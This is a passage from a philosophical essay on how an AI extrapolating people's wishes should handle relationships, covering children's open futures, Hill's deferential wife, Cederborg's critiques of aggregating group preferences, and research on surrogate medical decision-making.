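Parents also can't simply keep as many options open as possible. Sending Frieda to high school would make it easier for her to become a pianist but harder for her to live as an Amish farmer who has never seriously wanted anything else, and she couldn't easily get that back later. Someone has to judge what the options are worth to say which would be the greater loss. The political theorist William Galston objects that families can't help shaping children in specific ways. Murdoch notes in Feinberg's defence that Feinberg agreed. He expected parents to pass on their values by example and teaching, as long as the grown child remained free to choose. The article *No right to an open future* goes further, arguing that the sound claims people make in the name of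 this right already follow from the child's interests or from her other rights.

Feinberg's idea is more useful if an extrapolator considers all the adults a child might become through upbringings that gave her a growing say, and asks what they would agree on. They would all want to have learned to read, and to have both their legs. Parents can act on that agreement without first deciding which adult they are raising. Where the possible adults disagree, as the engineer and the farm mechanic would about high school, the parents still have to decide. A community that chooses how to educate its future members faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

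### Becoming a parent

Parents change while they bring up a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues, in "What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting" and in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), that this undermines the usual way of deciding whether to have one. People tell an undecided woman to imagine her life with and without a child, and choose the life she would prefer. Paul thinks the woman can't do this, because until she has a child she can't know what having one will be like for her, and so can't put a value on that option.

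The experience may also change what she values. She may now care most about her work and travelling. Two years after the birth she may care more about her child than about either, and be very glad she went ahead. Judged by her present preferences, she should perhaps stay childless, but she should have the child if judged by the preferences she would have as a mother. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches someone what she couldn't otherwise have known and changes what she values. Surveys of parents' happiness don't solve the problem, because they describe other people. Paul suggests that the woman might instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

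Paul may overstate how little people can know beforehand. A woman who brought up her younger brothers has a good idea of what the nights are like. An AI that could predict her reactions in detail might remove much of her ignorance, but her present preferences would still conflict with her later ones, and the AI would have to decide which counted as her volition.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, doubts that people usually acquire new values in a single leap. In *Aspiration* (2018) she discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class without yet loving the music. The student suspects there is more in it than she can hear, and works at hearing it. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", because the student acts for a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand later why the effort was worth it. People can come to parenthood in a similar way. They look after a niece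 for a weekend, spend a year discussing whether to have a child, have the baby and gradually learn to care for it as parents do, and much of that learning happens after the decision.

Callard's account also reverses the direction of Feinberg's regress. In aspiration, the earlier self looks up to the later one, whose fuller grasp of the value explains what the earlier self was doing, whereas we tend to assume that the earlier self has to authorise the later one. If a woman is already trying to become someone who cares about a child as a good mother does, her own aspiration gives the extrapolator a direction to follow.

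Extrapolation can't always follow the direction of a person's aspirations. A baby doesn't aspire to anything, so Callard's account doesn't help with Yudkowsky's infants. An aspirant may also be wrong about the value she aspires to. Someone can work for years to appreciate a guru who has nothing to teach, and by the end she may be sure that his teaching is worthwhile. A pregnant woman can aspire to be a good mother, but hardly to be a good mother to her particular daughter, whom she hasn't met.

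### How much children shape their parents

Psychologists have tried to estimate how much children influence the way their parents treat them, partly by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, they are probably responding to traits that the children's genes influence. *Parenting as a Reaction Evoked by Children's Genotype* (Avinun and Knafo, 2014) combined 32 such studies. Children's genes accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in parenting, the environment that twins share for 43 per cent, and the environment they don't share for 34 per cent.

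The 23 per cent describes differences across many families. It doesn't mean that a child causes roughly a quarter of what her mother does. It also leaves out some of the child's influence. If one identical twin falls ill and her parents become more protective of her, that counts as unshared environment, as does measurement error. The shared environment includes anything that leads parents to treat both twins alike, such as their income or their ideas about raising children.

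Some aspects of parenting depend on the child more than others do. Oliver, Trzaskowski and Plomin (2013), in *Genetics of Parenting*, used reports from the parents of more than 2,000 pairs of British twins at ages 9, 12 and 14. The children's genes accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in parents' feelings towards them but only 13 per cent of the variation in how parents controlled them. Perhaps parents decide on discipline largely by themselves, while how fond or exasperated they feel depends more on the child.

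The figures also depend on who answers the questions. *Etiological Influences on Perceptions of Parenting* reports that, when twins were nine, their parents' answers gave correlations of 0.93 for identical twins and 0.71 for same-sex fraternal twins. The children's answers gave 0.64 and 0.54. A common rough estimate of the genetic share is twice the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations, which is 44 per cent using the parents' answers and 20 per cent using the children's. One parent described the treatment of both twins, whereas each child described only their own.

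Training programmes are better evidence of cause and effect because they deliberately change one side. Cheung, Harden and Tucker-Drob (2016) cite studies in which teaching parents new skills supported the idea that parents influence children. They also cite a study in which training only the children in social skills improved the parenting they received. Children may also affect their parents' behaviour more as they get older, according to In-Mind's *The influential child*.

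Later researchers looked for the same influence in measured DNA instead of inferring it from twins. Runze, Bakermans‐Kranenburg and colleagues (2023), in *The polygenic and reactive nature of observed parenting*, studied parenting that observers had watched, using scores that add up many small genetic differences. Austerberry, Zayats and colleagues (2025), in *Evocative effects of children's education‐associated genetics on maternal parenting*, examined the question using a large Norwegian study of families.

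This evidence counts against an extrapolator that improves a child while holding her parents fixed. If a boy becomes easier to live with, his father will probably become gentler, and the boy will then be responding to a gentler father. But none of these studies measures what good parenting is. A father who shouts more at a difficult son is responding to him, though the son would no doubt prefer a different response. The studies also don't show whether a child changes her parents' idea of what a good parent is, as dependence of formation would require.

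### A cautious child and a reckless one

Marek takes his six-year-old daughter to a river where children jump off a low rock. If she is reckless, an ideal father checks the depth, stays within reach and forbids higher rocks. If she is cautious, he gets in first, holds out a hand and lets her take all afternoon to reach the water. Both responses could follow from the same rule, which is to let a child take risks she can recover from and to give her encouragement or restraint, whichever she lacks. Marek could have endorsed this rule before his daughter was born, for any child he might have.

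To apply the rule, Marek has to learn from his daughter how frightened she is and whether a hand on her back reassures or humiliates her. The answers may be different next summer, partly because of how he behaves this summer, but they don't change the rule. This is therefore dependence of content, and an extrapolator could take the rule from Marek and the facts from his daughter.

It would have to take the facts from the girl on the rock, not from a fearless, idealised version of her. An idealised Gusou could at least have advised Shun on how to treat the actual Gusou. But Gusou was a grown man with wishes to extrapolate, while a six-year-old could grow into many different advisers.

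Suppose she is cautious and Marek coaxes her a little further into the water every summer. At 25 she guides rafts down rapids and thanks him for not leaving her on the bank. Now suppose he sits on the bank with her instead, and she starts turning over stones to see what lives underneath. At 25 she studies mayflies and thanks him for not dragging her in. In both cases Marek followed his rule of supplying the courage she lacked, but when she was six, it wasn't settled whether she lacked courage or had a patience that would serve her well.

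Ruth, who might have become either a printmaker or a campaigner, could at least judge the two lives by the tastes she had at thirty. Marek's daughter has far fewer tastes to judge by, and he is helping to form the rest. He can't leave the decision to her extrapolated volition, because what he does this summer will partly determine what that volition is.

Marek changes as well. He came to the river thinking that timidity was a fault and that a good father cures it. After ten summers of turning over stones, he thinks most people rush past things, and he wishes he were slower himself. His old rule didn't contain that ideal. He got it from spending those summers with this child, who might never have developed it if he had coaxed her into the water.

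Even so, much doesn't depend on which woman she becomes. Both grown daughters are glad they learned to swim, and neither would have wanted him to laugh at her on the rock. Marek could have worked that out before she was born. To learn more, an extrapolator would have to model the two of them together, summer by summer, and it might well find the raft guide and the mayfly scientist equally likely. Marek can still follow his daughter's interest, helping her down when she edges towards the water and turning over another stone when she doesn't.

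## The deferential wife: a shared ideal that serves one party

Marek's daughter was too young to have settled ideals. An adult can have an ideal that she is proud of and shares with her husband, yet it may do him far more good than her. Thomas Hill (1991) describes such a wife in *Servility and self-respect*, an essay first published in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*.

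The woman in Hill's example buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. When he can get a better job in another city, she moves willingly and thinks the friends she leaves behind hardly matter by comparison. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She doesn't defer to him in some matters so that he will defer to her in others. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it.

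Hill thought something was morally wrong with servility, but he saw why it was hard to say what. If the deferential wife sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems entitled to complain. He looked for an answer in the old idea that people have duties to themselves, and in some remarks of Kant's that suggested to him a kind of self-respect incompatible with servility. An extrapolator has a more practical difficulty, because it is supposed to act on what she would want, and she seems to want to defer.

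Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, says that many women in unequal relationships, and probably most, are there because their other options were worse. To isolate the harder problem, he supposes that Hill's wife faces no violence, could divorce without ruin, and would choose to defer even if she had good alternatives. He admits that this is unrealistic. But if anything is still wrong under these assumptions, it must lie in what she values or in how she and her husband deal with each other.

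### Two people who both approve

Suppose an AI extrapolates the couple together, letting each respond to the other's changes. The husband learns how much his wife does for him. He becomes more grateful and starts picking up his own shoes, but he still thinks the arrangement is right. On bad days, his wife resents the ironing or misses her old friends, then feels ashamed and wishes she didn't mind. CEV's third condition would make her more the person she wishes she were, so she would mind these things less. After ten imagined years, she defers more completely than before, and neither of them would change anything further.

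The two volitions agree strongly, with hardly any muddle or spread, so this is an excellent result by Yudkowsky's measures. But Garnett points out that in a marriage where only the wife puts her spouse first, the husband's interests count twice, because both spouses look after them, and hers don't count at all. An AI that gave the two volitions equal weight would repeat this fault, because both would favour his career and neither would favour her friendships.

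The deferential wife is the main objection to joint extrapolation. Like Ruth's friends, the husband may have shaped the standards by which his wife judges her life. But unlike Col and Hana, he gains at her expense, so the couple's agreement is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for both.

Learning more might correct the wife's view of how much women matter. But Garnett argues that deference can be among a person's deepest values. The wife can acquire it through the same sort of upbringing that gives other people their values, and she can still endorse it after careful thought. If she believes that God asks her to defer, learning how capable women are may not change her mind.

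Perhaps the husband would change instead. After enough reflection, he might be ashamed of what he had accepted and want a wife with opinions of her own. But she would then acquire opinions because he wanted her to. In an online discussion of Hill's example, *How would you respond to the deferential wife scenario?*, one man says that his first wife was blissfully happy serving her family. He spent more than ten years getting her to be more autonomous and was proud when he succeeded, but her life slowly unravelled and they divorced. She might tell the story very differently, but even in his version, her independence sounds like his idea.

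The improved husband couldn't solve the problem by deferring to his wife in return, either. Garnett notes that if each of them most wants whatever the other wants, neither can form a wish for the other to satisfy.

### Telling deference from devotion

Many people put a husband or wife first without being dominated, so the objection needs a way to distinguish the two cases. Garnett defines "practical deference" by the reasons a person acts for. B is disposed to defer to A in this sense if B treats A's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about. Similarly, a robber's threat gives you an equally strong reason to do whatever he wants, whether that is handing over your money or standing on one leg. The wife behaves as if her husband's wishes had this force, although he doesn't threaten her.

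Love is a concern for someone's interests, which can differ from his wishes. Garnett imagines a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her, although his health is so bad that he would be better off in a care home. She would be obeying him if she took him in simply because he wanted it, but caring for him if she refused for his sake. Caring for someone can also mean granting a wish, since getting what we want is often good for us. For example, a parent may let a toddler wear her red shoes because it is good for her to make some choices, without treating her wishes as orders.

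Garnett compares Hill's deferential wife with a doting wife, who also moves house for her husband's career but won't help him to smoke. If he doesn't care about her interests in return, the marriage is unfair and he is exploiting her, but Garnett doesn't think she has lost her autonomy. He points out that nothing seems wrong when the husband dotes on his wife just as much, or when a parent puts a baby's needs far above her own. It would be strange if the wife's control over her own life depended on whether her husband was equally fond of her.

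This suggests a test in which an extrapolator keeps the couple married, changes only what the husband wants, and sees whether his wife's wishes follow. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a conventional marriage, and who chooses a husband with matching tastes. She seems to obey him in everything, but if he proposed giving it all up for a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Hill's wife would go with him, while the doting wife would want to know whether the move would be good for him.

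A simpler test is to ask the wife to explain herself. Andrea Westlund, whose work on deference Garnett discusses, looks at whether a deferential person can answer for her deference when challenged. If the wife can only repeat that her husband knows best, or changes the subject, there is reason to doubt that the commitment is really hers. Garnett agrees that deferential people often give evasive or parroted answers. They may be under pressure to hide their deference, even from themselves, and the husband may have supplied the reasons. But he adds that some see exactly what they are doing and can defend it.

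Westlund's test is better for finding out whether the wife has made the choice her own, and Garnett's for finding out whether her husband runs her life once she has made it. Both can be true, as in Garnett's comparison with a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists freely and then has to obey orders. The soldier directs her own life in that she chose to enlist, but she has given up directing it in that she now follows orders. An extrapolator that used only Westlund's test would approve of the marriage Hill describes, and one that used only Garnett's might override a choice the wife had thought hard about.

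### Extrapolating her without him

If the husband's influence is the problem, the AI could extrapolate the wife without him, telling her what other women have done with their lives and giving her time to think. She would probably give up some of her beliefs. If she thinks she is bad with money because he sighs whenever she opens a bill, she would find out that she is good with it. She might also discover tastes she had never had reason to notice.

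But if she is to think without him, someone has to decide what her life without him was like. She could be a widow, or divorced, or a woman who never met him, and each would have different wishes, as the two Ruths did. Her ideal may also be older than the marriage. If she learned at home and in church that women should serve their families, she might still want a husband to serve after we remove this one.

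Her upbringing could also be removed, on the ground that it taught her to want too little. Philosophers call wishes shrunk to fit poor options "adaptive preferences". Like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, a wife who could never have had a career may decide that she never wanted one. An AI that gave her exactly what she asked for would make her poor options permanent, which is a good reason not to treat her contentment as decisive.

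It doesn't follow that the AI may discard these wishes. According to Garnett, the philosopher Serene Khader argues that a preference can be fully a person's own even if she formed it in bad conditions and it keeps her from living well. In Khader's view, we can criticise the deferential life as a bad one without saying that the woman who chose it lacked autonomy. If bad conditions were enough to disqualify a wish, the AI could ignore most of what poor and oppressed people say they want and substitute its own guesses. It should offer the wife better options and see what she does with them, which is slower but leaves her able to refuse.

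Some of the wife's wishes deserve to survive extrapolation. Over twenty years she may have nursed her husband's mother, grown fond of his difficult brother and promised to look after her husband when he is old. A version of her who never married him would have none of these commitments, but that wouldn't show that he had imposed them. Comparing people with their unmarried selves would also remove Jim's more liberal faith, which he owed to Tammy, and most of what is good in most marriages. Keeping the husband in the model and changing his wishes is a more precise test, because it identifies what she does only because he wants her to.

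Even an accurate extrapolation of the wife alone would leave the AI with an awkward choice. Garnett argues that someone who wants to be subject to another person's will can't fully author her own life. Either the other person directs her, or somebody prevents this and she has to direct herself against her will, and so isn't living the life she wants. Garnett therefore thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to instill such a disposition in someone, for example by teaching one's daughters to defer to men. An AI that turned the wife into the woman who never minded the ironing would be doing something similar, though she had asked for it.

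### Steve, Dave and the group

Another approach still extrapolates the couple together but gives her special control over wishes that concern her. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals it would be safe to give a powerful AI, argues that any scheme for acting on many people's wishes needs this kind of protection. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a version of the proposal in which a delegate for each extrapolated person bargains over what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although it won't, and this rule gives small minorities bargaining power.

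It also gives the most to the people who want to do the most harm. In Cederborg's example, a few fanatics think everyone else deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates will vote for it unless the others offer them something. Since the others have to treat even a tiny vote as carrying some risk, they will agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be horrifying. Dropping the random draw doesn't solve the problem, because a united 51 per cent could then have the AI hurt the other 49 per cent, even if the majority only mildly liked the idea, as Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*.

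Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. His example is Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over the AI. The AI's goals for Steve matter most to him, and in a scheme of this kind other people's preferences determine those goals almost entirely. Steve also can't count on "the group" to object if the result is cruel. A group has no wishes until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, and different rules produce very different ones. Cederborg compares this with extrapolating one man, who might want to upload his mind to a computer and let all his cells die. This would be bad for the cells, but that wouldn't show that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Cederborg concludes that we shouldn't assume that what a group wants will be good for its members either.

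He then describes Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop liking it, and they all feel equally strongly. Nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants must change Dave, but it must leave him alone if it gives each person real influence over the preferences it adopts about that person. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both. He also concludes that a safe AI has to give people this influence, though he doesn't think that is enough to make it safe.

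The example is a little artificial, because real people do have views about autonomy. If most of them wanted the AI to leave individuals alone, a scheme based on the group's wishes would protect Dave's knuckles too. But that protection would last only as long as the others wanted it, which is a good reason to build it in from the start. The problem doesn't seem to require a large group, either. A reader of the 2023 post remarked that five people choosing between cake and spanking could get a bad result if one of them was a sadist. Hill's case involves only a married couple, and both spouses vote the same way.

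### A veto inside a marriage

Cederborg's 2023 post suggests that the AI should take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI's doing so. This rule would stop the fanatics but do very little for Hill's wife. Her husband wants her to dress as he likes and give up her job, and if the AI asks whether it may take these preferences into account, she'll say yes because he wants her to. The rule gives people a veto, which protects those who object, as Dave does, but her husband would in effect control hers.

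The AI could refuse to accept her answer. Garnett similarly doubts whether a wife can validly consent to join a complex medical study if she says "ask my husband" when invited. But if the wife's own approval doesn't count, somebody else has to use the veto for her. That could be her extrapolated self, which Cederborg's wording, "would approve", perhaps allows. The result would then depend on whether the AI extrapolates her with her husband or without him, which is the question the veto was supposed to help with.

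The part of the rule about well-being also lets in many wishes about other people. The husband may sincerely think that women are happiest when they serve. Partners who push each other towards their own ideals may believe they are helping, and families that overrule a patient usually say it is for the patient's good. If Dave's neighbours worried about his joints, their wish to change him would count as concern for his well-being, and the AI could take it into account over his objection. Someone would have to decide what genuine concern is, which is often what a married couple are arguing about.

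A stricter veto would drop the exception for well-being and require the person's approval every time. It would protect Dave better, but it might seem to rule out hopes that people ought to have for each other. A woman hopes her husband will stop drinking. The man who quarrelled with his brother hopes his brother will forgive him, and Shun wanted his father to love him. Jointly defined ideals contain many wishes about the other person, who may not approve of them.

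This worry partly confuses having a hope with getting an AI to carry it out. The strict veto would leave the woman free to tell her husband that he is drinking too much, to ask him to stop and to leave if he doesn't. It would only prevent the AI from trying to change him because she wished it. That seems right for the brother too, since the man would hardly want forgiveness that an AI had arranged without the brother's agreement. Most hopes of this kind wouldn't be vetoed anyway. Mary, for example, would be glad for an AI to know that John hopes she will enjoy dinner parties.

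The strict veto has a drawback when a person can't see what he is doing. The drinker who refuses all help may thank his wife in five years, but an AI that waited for his approval would have done nothing for him. An exception for emergencies would help, as it did when Amanda was about to gamble away the rent. The veto also has a loophole, because a person can phrase a demand on someone else as a wish about their own life. The woman can say that she wants to live with a sober man, but the husband in Hill's example can equally say that he wants to be a man whose wife obeys him. The AI would have to look at what each wish requires of the other person.

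### Whether she should move

The safeguards work very differently in one decision from Hill's example, where the husband has a job offer in another city and his wife is willing to move. The AI could compare her with the woman she would be outside the marriage, give her a veto over wishes about herself, or guarantee that she can leave the marriage.

In the comparison, she stays near her friends if he is absent. That is worth knowing, and she may never have considered it. But almost any married person would have less reason to move without the marriage, including a man who follows his wife to a job she loves, so the finding can't show that moving would be a mistake. If the AI also changes which city the husband prefers in the model and finds that she would be just as eager to go to any city he named, it has better evidence that she is deferring. It still doesn't know what she would choose if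 she stopped deferring, and she may not yet have enough settled preferences of her own for there to be an answer.

The veto hardly affects the decision. His wish to take the job is about his own career, although it would change her life completely. His wish that she come with him is about her, but she approves of it. The veto is still worth having because she could use it against a husband who wanted to humiliate her, provided she could still mind being humiliated.

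A guaranteed option to leave would also make no difference to the wife Garnett imagines, because he supposes that she can already leave and doesn't want to. It would help the many real wives he set aside, who defer because leaving would ruin them. For them, the guarantee has to cover more than permission to leave. One contributor to the online discussion doubts that a woman is really free to go if she would leave with what she can carry and enough cash for a day, and points out that years of deferring would erode her professional skills. The move could also weaken the guarantee by taking her away from friends who might have put her up. An AI that wanted to keep the guarantee effective would make sure that she had money in her own name and could still visit those friends, and it would stop acting on the couple's shared wishes if she left.

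The option also has the advantage that the AI doesn't have to know what she really wants. A mistaken comparison could end a marriage she was right to value, and a mistaken ruling on the veto could leave her subject to her husband's wishes. If the AI guarantees an exit she never uses, it has wasted some money. The option should therefore come first, and the AI should give her the comparison if she asks for it. The AI should be slower to help her become more deferential, even at her request, because a woman who no longer minds anything is unlikely to use the exit. If she has the money, the friends and the information and still wants to go with him, the AI can tell her what it expects her to miss, but it should let her go.

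## A family deciding on a patient's treatment

The AI could ask Hill's wife whether she wanted to move, but some patients can't answer questions, so doctors ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Hospitals did this long before anyone proposed that an AI should extrapolate people, and researchers have measured how well it works.

Suppose Olive, who is 76, has a severe stroke. She can no longer speak, swallow or follow what people say to her. The doctors ask her daughter Joan whether to put in a feeding tube. Olive left no written instructions. After visiting her sister in a nursing home she once said, "Don't let me get like that," but she didn't say whether she meant the confusion, the wheelchair or the smell of the place.

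### What substituted judgment asks

If a patient can't decide for herself and hasn't chosen anyone to do it for her, most US states direct doctors to a relative, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The relative, or "surrogate", is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made if able, a standard called substituted judgment.

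*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on whether anyone could make such predictions for children, separates two parts of the standard. The first is the counterfactual question of what Olive would have decided about the tube if she had been able to decide. The second is the moral claim that the right choice is whatever she would have decided. Joan might answer the question confidently and still reject the claim because she thinks her mother would have chosen badly.

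Substituted judgment idealizes a person far less than CEV does. Joan imagines Olive able to decide and aware of the stroke, but no wiser and no closer to the person she wished she were. The result should be at what Yudkowsky calls short distance, meaning that Olive would readily agree with it if she could hear it. Substituted judgment is also normally a separate extrapolation, because Joan has to say what her mother would choose, not what the two of them would have decided after a long talk.

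### How often relatives are right

The same three researchers had reviewed the evidence a year earlier in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which covers 16 studies with a common design. Patients read about imagined situations in which they could no longer decide for themselves and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one situation, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is breathing with a machine and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

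The studies used 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly identified the patient's wishes 68 per cent of the time. Those whom patients had picked did no better than those who were simply next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that anyone will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. In the situations where they could make the comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent, so knowing the patient seems to have given the surrogates no advantage. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent, probably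 because these situations were easier.

A later study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows that surrogates can be right most of the time while doing little better than chance. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that they would. If the researchers had paired surrogates with patients at random, about 95.1 per cent of the pairs would still have agreed. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the improvement over chance by the greatest improvement possible, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Here it is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the worst of the four scenarios it was −0.02.

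People seem to overestimate how well they know their partners' wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek et al., 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners had said. More than 80 per cent felt they knew these wishes rather well or very well. When asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after losing mental capacity with little hope of regaining it, 81 per cent answered correctly. But about 95 per cent of the people surveyed said they would refuse, so a stranger who guessed "refuse" every time could have done better. 42 per cent could not correctly say whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. People who felt they knew their partner's wishes very well were somewhat more accurate than the rest but still made many mistakes.

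Surrogates may go wrong partly because they consult their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) found in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* that people thought they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of the errors might also come from differences in the partners' willingness to take risks. Joan might know that her mother hated nursing homes and still be more willing than Olive to gamble on a recovery.

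Talking may help more than the 2006 review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* tabulates studies in which patients imagined having dementia or similar conditions. In one study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, accuracy was higher when the two had discussed the patient's preferences. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher did better than those who hadn't. These studies are small, but hearing someone explain what she cares about plausibly helps more than a vague promise not to let her "get like that".

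*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) criticizes this whole line of research. It compares the studies to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that the preoccupation with how often surrogates "get it right" has kept researchers from studying how surrogates decide.

The design is a particular problem for jointly defined wishes because it treats the answer the patient gave alone as correct. Suppose Olive had ticked "no feeding tube" on a questionnaire, but would have accepted a tube for a month once Joan told her that her son Peter was trying to get home from Australia. If Joan predicted that her mother would accept the tube, the researchers would mark her wrong. The 68 per cent therefore measures how well relatives predict what patients say by themselves, not what patients would have said after talking to them.

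### How much say patients want their relatives to have

Accuracy matters less if Olive would have preferred Joan to decide, and many patients seem to want that. In HELP, an American project on older hospital patients, 71 per cent of 513 patients said that, if they could no longer decide, they would rather leave decisions about resuscitation to their family and doctor than have their own stated preferences followed. In SUPPORT, a similar project on seriously ill patients, 78 per cent of 646 said the same. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of several studies, reports that over half of patients preferred a surrogate to decide for them if they lost capacity, and that this preference was especially noticeable in Asian populations.

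Other surveys seem to conflict with this. Asked what a procedure for making these decisions should achieve, most patients put getting the treatment they would have chosen ahead of sparing their family stress. The two results are compatible if patients trust their families to know what they want. In that case the Swiss figures are worrying, because patients are leaving the decision to relatives who know less about their wishes than either group thinks. But a patient may also want her daughter to decide for reasons other than accuracy, for instance because Joan will have to live with the result. A question about resuscitation with two possible answers doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of patient.

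Patients and relatives also worry about each other. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* reports on 218 patients and members of their families, who chose what mattered from a list. More patients than relatives chose "not being a burden to others" (75 per cent to 59), and more relatives than patients chose a longer life (52 per cent to 37). If Olive and Joan are like these families, Olive would refuse the tube partly to spare Joan, and Joan would ask for it partly because she doesn't regard her mother as a burden. A long talk might well change what one of them wanted.

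### Relatives' interests and the family's authority

Under substituted judgment, Joan's interests already count if Olive cared about them. Joan can truthfully say, "Mum would refuse, because she wouldn't want me to give up my job." But if Olive had never thought about her daughter's job, the standard would give it no weight.

In *What About the Family?*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1990) argues that an ethic of patient autonomy ignores the interests of relatives, and that recognising those interests as legitimate would require basic changes in both ethical theory and medical practice. He holds that treatment decisions have to take account of everyone close to the patient, and that patients have a duty to protect their families from the effects of their illness. There is a good deal to be said for this view. An illness can change relatives' lives as much as a move to another country, and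 we would think badly of a man who moved his family abroad without asking how it would affect them.

Relatives may have bad interests as well as good ones. Peter, for example, might want his inheritance. But Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's interviews suggest that telling surrogates to ignore their own interests doesn't remove them. If Joan is allowed to say that she can't nurse her mother for ten years, the doctors can discuss it with her and perhaps find some help. Otherwise, she may tell them that her mother would have refused the tube, and perhaps believe it.

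Relatives' interests can carry weight in a treatment decision without the relatives making that decision. Blustein (1993), in *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking*, argues that neither fairness nor the importance of community justifies giving a patient's family authority over treatment while the patient can still decide. If Olive were well, she could have a duty to consider Joan's job and still be the person who decides.

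The philosopher Ruiping Fan defends the family's authority in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). He argues that Western and East Asian medical ethics rest on two principles with no common content, rather than on one principle of autonomy that people apply differently in different places. The Western principle requires self-determination. Under it, a person's good is subjective and independence is valued. The East Asian principle requires family-determination, meaning that the patient and her relatives decide as a unit. On this view, the good is objective and the value to promote is "harmonious dependence".

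If Fan is right, Joan and Peter should be working out what is good for their mother, and substituted judgment is the wrong standard because Olive's own preferences are only part of the evidence. An extrapolator would have to start from the family instead of from Olive. But if Joan and Peter disagree, the extrapolator faces Cederborg's problem with groups, and a rule such as deferring to the eldest child would favour one of them. Dependence can also be less harmonious than it looks, so a family with authority over treatment would need the same kind of safeguards as the deferential wife.

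Some objections come from within the Confucian tradition Fan appeals to. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that classical Confucian harmony means peaceful coordination among people with different moral personalities. It doesn't require them to agree, whereas family-determination aims at agreement. Kwan's reading fits the sons who argued with their fathers.

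*Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* challenges the claim that the two principles share nothing, arguing that respect for autonomy, properly specified, is compatible with decisions made by families. One way to reconcile them is to treat a patient's choice to let her family decide as an exercise of her own autonomy. This fits the patients in HELP and SUPPORT well. Fan could reply that a family's authority doesn't come from the patient's permission. In most cases nobody could tell the difference, but it would matter if the patient changed her mind and asked for the decision back.

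### The death of Li Liyun

The best-known Chinese case about a relative's consent is that of Li Liyun, a 22-year-old migrant worker who died in a Beijing hospital on 21 November 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poverty, lack of information fatal for Chinese woman, baby*, she and her partner, Xiao Zhijun, were so poor that they sometimes went three days without food. She was nine months pregnant and had a bad cough, but they couldn't afford medicine or a check-up. When she had trouble breathing, Xiao took her to a clinic, which sent her to the hospital. Doctors said she had severe pneumonia and that only an emergency caesarean could save her and the baby. Xiao refused to sign the consent form, and both died.

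Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that the operation cost about 7,000 yuan and that Xiao earned 700 yuan a month. The hospital offered to operate for free, but he didn't believe it, according to Beijing Review's *Should Doctors Be Allowed to Impose Operations on Patients?* (2007). He had some reason to be suspicious. Xinhua's *Woman's death sparks call for gov't aid to poor* (2007) reported that he had asked government departments about a free delivery and found no scheme that would help, and that migrant workers didn't qualify for urban residents' basic insurance. Li's parents later sued the hospital, alleging that it had treated her badly and hadn't told the family about her condition. Shine reported that the hospital had been cleared.

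A 1994 regulation then in force required a relative's signature for surgery as well as the patient's consent. The public argued about whether the hospital should have operated without Xiao's permission. Li's death is strong evidence against letting one relative's refusal block an emergency operation, especially when the relative is frightened and distrusts the people asking him to sign.

The case is much weaker evidence against family decisions in general. Xiao decided alone, and if her parents' complaint was true, the wider family never had a chance to discuss the operation. There is also no sign that he refused because he thought Li would rather die. He seems to have been wrong about the facts, as Fred was about the diamond, and would presumably have signed if he had understood her illness and believed the offer. Fan's principle doesn't clearly support his refusal either. If a patient's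 good is objective, Xiao could be wrong about it, and it is hard to see how Li's death could have been good for her.

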